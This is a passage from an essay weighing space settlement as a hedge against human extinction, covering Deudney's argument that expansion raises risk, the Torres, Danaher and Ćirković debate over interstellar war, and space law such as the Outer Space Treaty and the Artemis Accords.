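The comparison with dinosaurs also concerns one of the smallest dangers. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, if the future lasts a billion years, removing all of this century's risk from large asteroids would be worth as much as settling space about 24 days sooner. SpaceX also owns Musk's AI company, xAI, and Ord considers AI a thousand times as dangerous this century as all natural disasters combined.

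Condon cites reports that SpaceX hoped to raise about $75 billion. At an assumed $1 billion each, that would pay for 75 refuges, although the company is raising money for much more than settlement. SpaceX warns in its filing that its more ambitious plans may not be commercially viable, according to Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*.

Investors can have ordinary financial reasons to pay for cheaper rockets. SpaceX's satellite internet business made $4.4 billion in operating income in 2025, and people can buy shares for that reason without having a view about the far future.

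### Whether expansion adds danger

Settling space is worthwhile as insurance against human extinction only if it doesn't make extinction more likely. Daniel Deudney, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that it would. According to *Not so dark skies*, a reply to the book in The Space Review, he concludes that people should not attempt it at all, or should wait several centuries.

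Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists hostile relations between settlements, natural threats, the loss of existing restraints and new forms of domination among the dangers Deudney expects to grow. Asteroids are a natural threat that people could turn into weapons once they had learned to move them. Restraints on AI might also fail. Deudney expects that people on Earth couldn't stop a distant colony from building a dangerous system, according to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*.

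In the review *Dark Skies* (2023), Bayesian Investor, one of the people Deudney criticises, praises Deudney's account of his opponents' views but finds little support for his prediction that his own policies would turn out better. This is a serious gap because staying on Earth is dangerous too.

The time lost by waiting hardly matters to the comparison. A 300-year wait uses up three ten-millionths of a billion-year future. But at Ord's rate, natural disasters alone would have about a 3-in-10,000 chance of ending humanity in those 300 years, which is a thousand times as large. Deudney's recommendation therefore depends on whether settlements would create more danger than they protect against. Nobody has measured either effect, but the protection would come mostly from independent settlements, and a military race in space could begin long before anyone had built one.

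Émile Torres made a related argument in 2018 about settlements much farther apart, and John Danaher reconstructs it in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people need a powerful authority to keep them from fighting. Torres thinks nobody could establish one across interstellar distances, because settlers would develop into different species, could not communicate quickly, and might have weapons too destructive for deterrence to work. People who settle space therefore can't rule out a catastrophic war. Torres recommends the maximin rule, under which we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and concludes that the longer we delay settlement, the better.

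Danaher replies that distance could make war less likely. People usually fight over resources that both sides can reach, and settlers 200 light years apart would have little reason to care what the others were doing. He also objects to letting a barely plausible disaster decide the matter, since every option has some conceivable disaster attached to it. (He is mistaken in one respect. He describes Bostrom as recommending haste, which is the conclusion that Bostrom considers and then rejects.)

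Ćirković argues that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement alike. Messages between planets take minutes or hours, and messages to nearby stars take years, which he compares to communication in ancient empires. Only settlements thousands of light years apart or more would be as isolated as Torres supposes. Ćirković also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would need the energy equivalent of the entire mass of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun, and that the destruction would take tens of millions of years.

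Ćirković is less convincing when he claims that our distant descendants will outgrow the aggression that humans evolved. Groups without that instinct could still fight over conflicting goals, as he partly concedes. But he does show that Torres's argument is a weak objection to a base on the Moon or Mars, where the delays are short and an authority on Earth might still enforce rules.

Another worry is that settlement could succeed and make the universe worse. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) thinks settlement would probably increase total suffering even if humans stayed in control, for instance by spreading wild animals to other worlds. He doesn't recommend opposing it, because many people care deeply about humanity's future in space. He would rather work on making that future good if it happens. Torres makes similar claims, and Ćirković objects that they leave out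 the good lives settlement would also create, and that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth if humanity dies out.

### Rules made before people leave

If rules become harder to enforce as people spread through space, the best time to agree on them may be before people leave. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast observed that everyone still lives on Earth or just above it. People will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so we might want to decide now on some things that should hold for all our descendants.

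Armstrong and Sandberg's method of expansion makes this more important. In traditional accounts, settlers hop from star to star over many generations, so their values have plenty of time to change. With direct launches, only two or three generations of probes would separate the first civilisation from almost every star, so whoever programmed the first probes might determine how people or machines used most of the reachable universe.

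The main existing rule is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which leaves space free for all countries to explore and use but forbids them to claim territory there by any means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. It leaves unclear who owns extracted material. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract, and under the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement of 2020, extraction doesn't in itself amount to claiming territory. A United Nations working group has until 2027 to recommend principles for the use of space resources.

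Countries may settle the question in practice first. According to NDTV, an order President Trump signed in December 2025 calls for the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost, and a nuclear reactor ready to launch to the Moon, by 2030. A reactor needs a safety zone around it. If other countries have to stay out of that zone, whoever builds first at a good site could control the site without formally claiming it.

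Work on such rules could be worth as much as work on survival. If survival is already likely, a project with a one-in-10,000 chance of making the whole settled future 1% better is worth about as much as raising the probability of survival by one in a million, or as arriving a thousand years sooner. The work could also be inexpensive, since it would require lawyers and diplomats rather than rockets.

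Making the rules last is difficult. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, and settlers a century's travel away might ignore a treaty signed on Earth. A bad rule could also become permanent, such as one that gave most of space to the first companies to arrive. Forethought's temporary bans and renewable treaties carry less of this risk than dividing up the galaxy now.

Some rules for space would also be useful immediately. Perkovich (2022), reviewing *Dark Skies*, warns that accidents or conflicts in orbit could set off a cascade of debris and collisions. He argues that wellbeing on Earth depends on rules that keep space secure and usable. Weather forecasts, navigation and communications rely on satellites, so a government can justify paying to prevent such a cascade by the harm it would do to people alive today.
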